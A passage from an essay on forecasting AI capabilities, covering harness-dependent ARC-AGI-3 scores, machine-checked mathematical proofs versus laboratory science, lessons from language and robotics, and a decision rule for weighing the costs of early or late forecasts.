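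With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows results at several settings for how long the model may reason.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
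| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both figures depend partly on how many actions the model takes compared with people who are new to the game, so neither is the share of games won (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

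The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, because every company's model can use the Standard harness. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with it in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. This comparison credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the older model's score.

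The 99.9% result is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do, since a customer would normally use the better software. It also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer.

Older models may have had much of this ability too. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test them against what has happened and plan its moves inside that program. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weaker evidence than Astra's because they come from the published games, ARC Prize has not verified them, and the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better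 result. Still, if they are even roughly right, a low score in July was due more to the software than to limits on what the models could learn to do.

Astra's result should raise forecasts for digital tasks in which a system has to learn unfamiliar rules by trial and error, such as using a new program. The games were new to it, it had no instructions, and the best results needed only general features that OpenAI offers to its customers. The result is much weaker evidence about how well a robot would work in a kitchen, because in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the goal is fixed, and nothing happens while the model thinks. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the real world's complexity and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do.

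### From proofs to experiments

According to *AI #190*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in early October 2026. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In July the company had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops passes through every link exactly twice.

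Open problems are good unseen test cases, because the training data is unlikely to contain their solutions. Checking is also unusually reliable because nobody has to trust the model about the proof, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A model can therefore try many approaches, throw away the failures and learn from the rest.

A laboratory experiment is a slower check, and it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Experiments confirm 80% of the true ones but also, by chance or through some flaw, 5% of the false ones. That makes 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of the confirmed hypotheses are true. Repeating the experiments on those 58 would raise the share to about 72%, if the errors are independent, but would take another round of work. A proof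 checker would have rejected almost all the false hypotheses the first time.

Better reasoning could still speed up laboratory science a great deal by improving the hypotheses. If 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same experiment would confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so 64% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true after a single round. Choosing better experiments also saves time. If a project has 20 rounds, each with a week of planning and a two-week experiment, it takes 60 weeks. Faster planning alone could shorten it to 40 weeks at best. With a model that plans instantly and chooses experiments so well that half as many are enough, the project would take 20 weeks.

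Erdil applies his version of Moravec's paradox to science, and expects scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement. Laboratories would then need people for manual work longer than for theory. AlphaFold fits his view, although it was a specialised program trained on laboratory measurements. Fields with large existing datasets or accurate simulations should benefit first. Progress should come last where research depends on long trials in animals or people, because a model can't shorten a two-year trial to a week.

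The results in mathematics therefore justify earlier predicted dates for analysing data, finding errors in arguments and designing experiments, but a smaller change for confirmed discoveries. *Toward Better AI Milestones* suggests looking for several discoveries in different fields, since one could be luck. Each should be good enough to publish whoever made it, and should come from a general system rather than a specialised one like AlphaFold. Another good sign would be experiments confirming a model's hypotheses clearly more often than those of experts in the same field. If that doesn't happen after a few years of serious attempts, the predicted dates for laboratory science should be later, however many theorems the models have proved.

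### "It worked in language" and "it failed in robotics"

People often cite language to argue that progress will be fast, or robots to argue that it will be slow, without considering the conditions in each domain, such as the amount of data available. Language had plentiful data, so success there is weak evidence about domains without it, as the calculation with invented numbers showed.

Failure in robotics is also a poor guide, because it could have several causes. If robots failed for lack of recordings, that doesn't count against deep learning in weather forecasting, which has decades of measurements. If the problem was that practice is slow and expensive, it matters for laboratory science but not for software. If the models were good enough except for their reliability, they might already be useful where errors do little harm. Robotics also includes walking, where deep learning has done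 well, and not just handling objects.

Poor results can also become outdated quickly. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was 0.51%, but this didn't prove that language models can't learn the rules of a new game. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness. Robots will probably improve more slowly because they can't practise as fast, and a forecast should be based on that reason rather than on their poor past results.

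Either argument is more useful if it includes the cause. If robots handle objects unreliably because developers have few recordings and practice is expensive, a forecaster can work out which other domains may have the same problem and what news would change the forecast. That explanation could also be proved wrong, for example if a model with far more data and practice still handled objects unreliably.

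### What each kind of mistake costs

Investors who expect a capability too early can lose their money, and people who planned around it can be harmed too. Patnam writes that nearly two million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030 and that bringing factories back to the United States depends on automation. If a government cuts worker training because it expects robots to fill those jobs, and the robots arrive five years late, it will have neither the robots nor the trained workers in the meantime. Expecting too much can also lead people to use a system before it is reliable enough.

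Underestimates can do harm for years before anyone notices, because a plan that ignores a capability looks sensible until the capability arrives. Erdil criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. It assumes that AI can affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those is worth the cost, and that each saves about 15%:

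0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007.

The arithmetic is correct, but the first two numbers describe the AI of the time. If both rose to 60% and the saving per task stayed the same, the result would be 5.4%, nearly eight times as much. Erdil objects that most of the gains over ten years should come from tasks that AI can't yet do, which this method leaves out.

For governments and safety teams, the greatest danger is having too little time to prepare. In early December 2026, three US government bodies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. thezvi, in *AI #197*, treats this as a warning that AI will gain abilities that people had not considered, but adds that the situation is not yet clear. Whatever the cause, replacing encryption across banks, hospitals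 and government offices takes years, so starting early is very valuable.

It is tempting to deal with these costs by adjusting the forecast itself, so that safety teams give early dates and investors late ones. It is better to keep one honest forecast and consider the costs when deciding what to do. Preparing is worthwhile if

p > C / L,

where p is the probability that the capability arrives in time to matter, C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss that preparing would prevent. If a testing programme costs $5 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, it is worth having at any probability above 2.5%. A company that builds a factory around future robots, and stands to gain $30 million if they arrive on time and lose $50 million if they don't, needs a probability above 62.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% should therefore pay for the testing and not build the factory.

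The two decisions also depend on different dates in the forecast. If a regulator needs four years to write rules and train inspectors, it should look at the chance that the capability arrives within four years, even if the median date is much later. The laundry forecast above gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so starting the work then would be too late.
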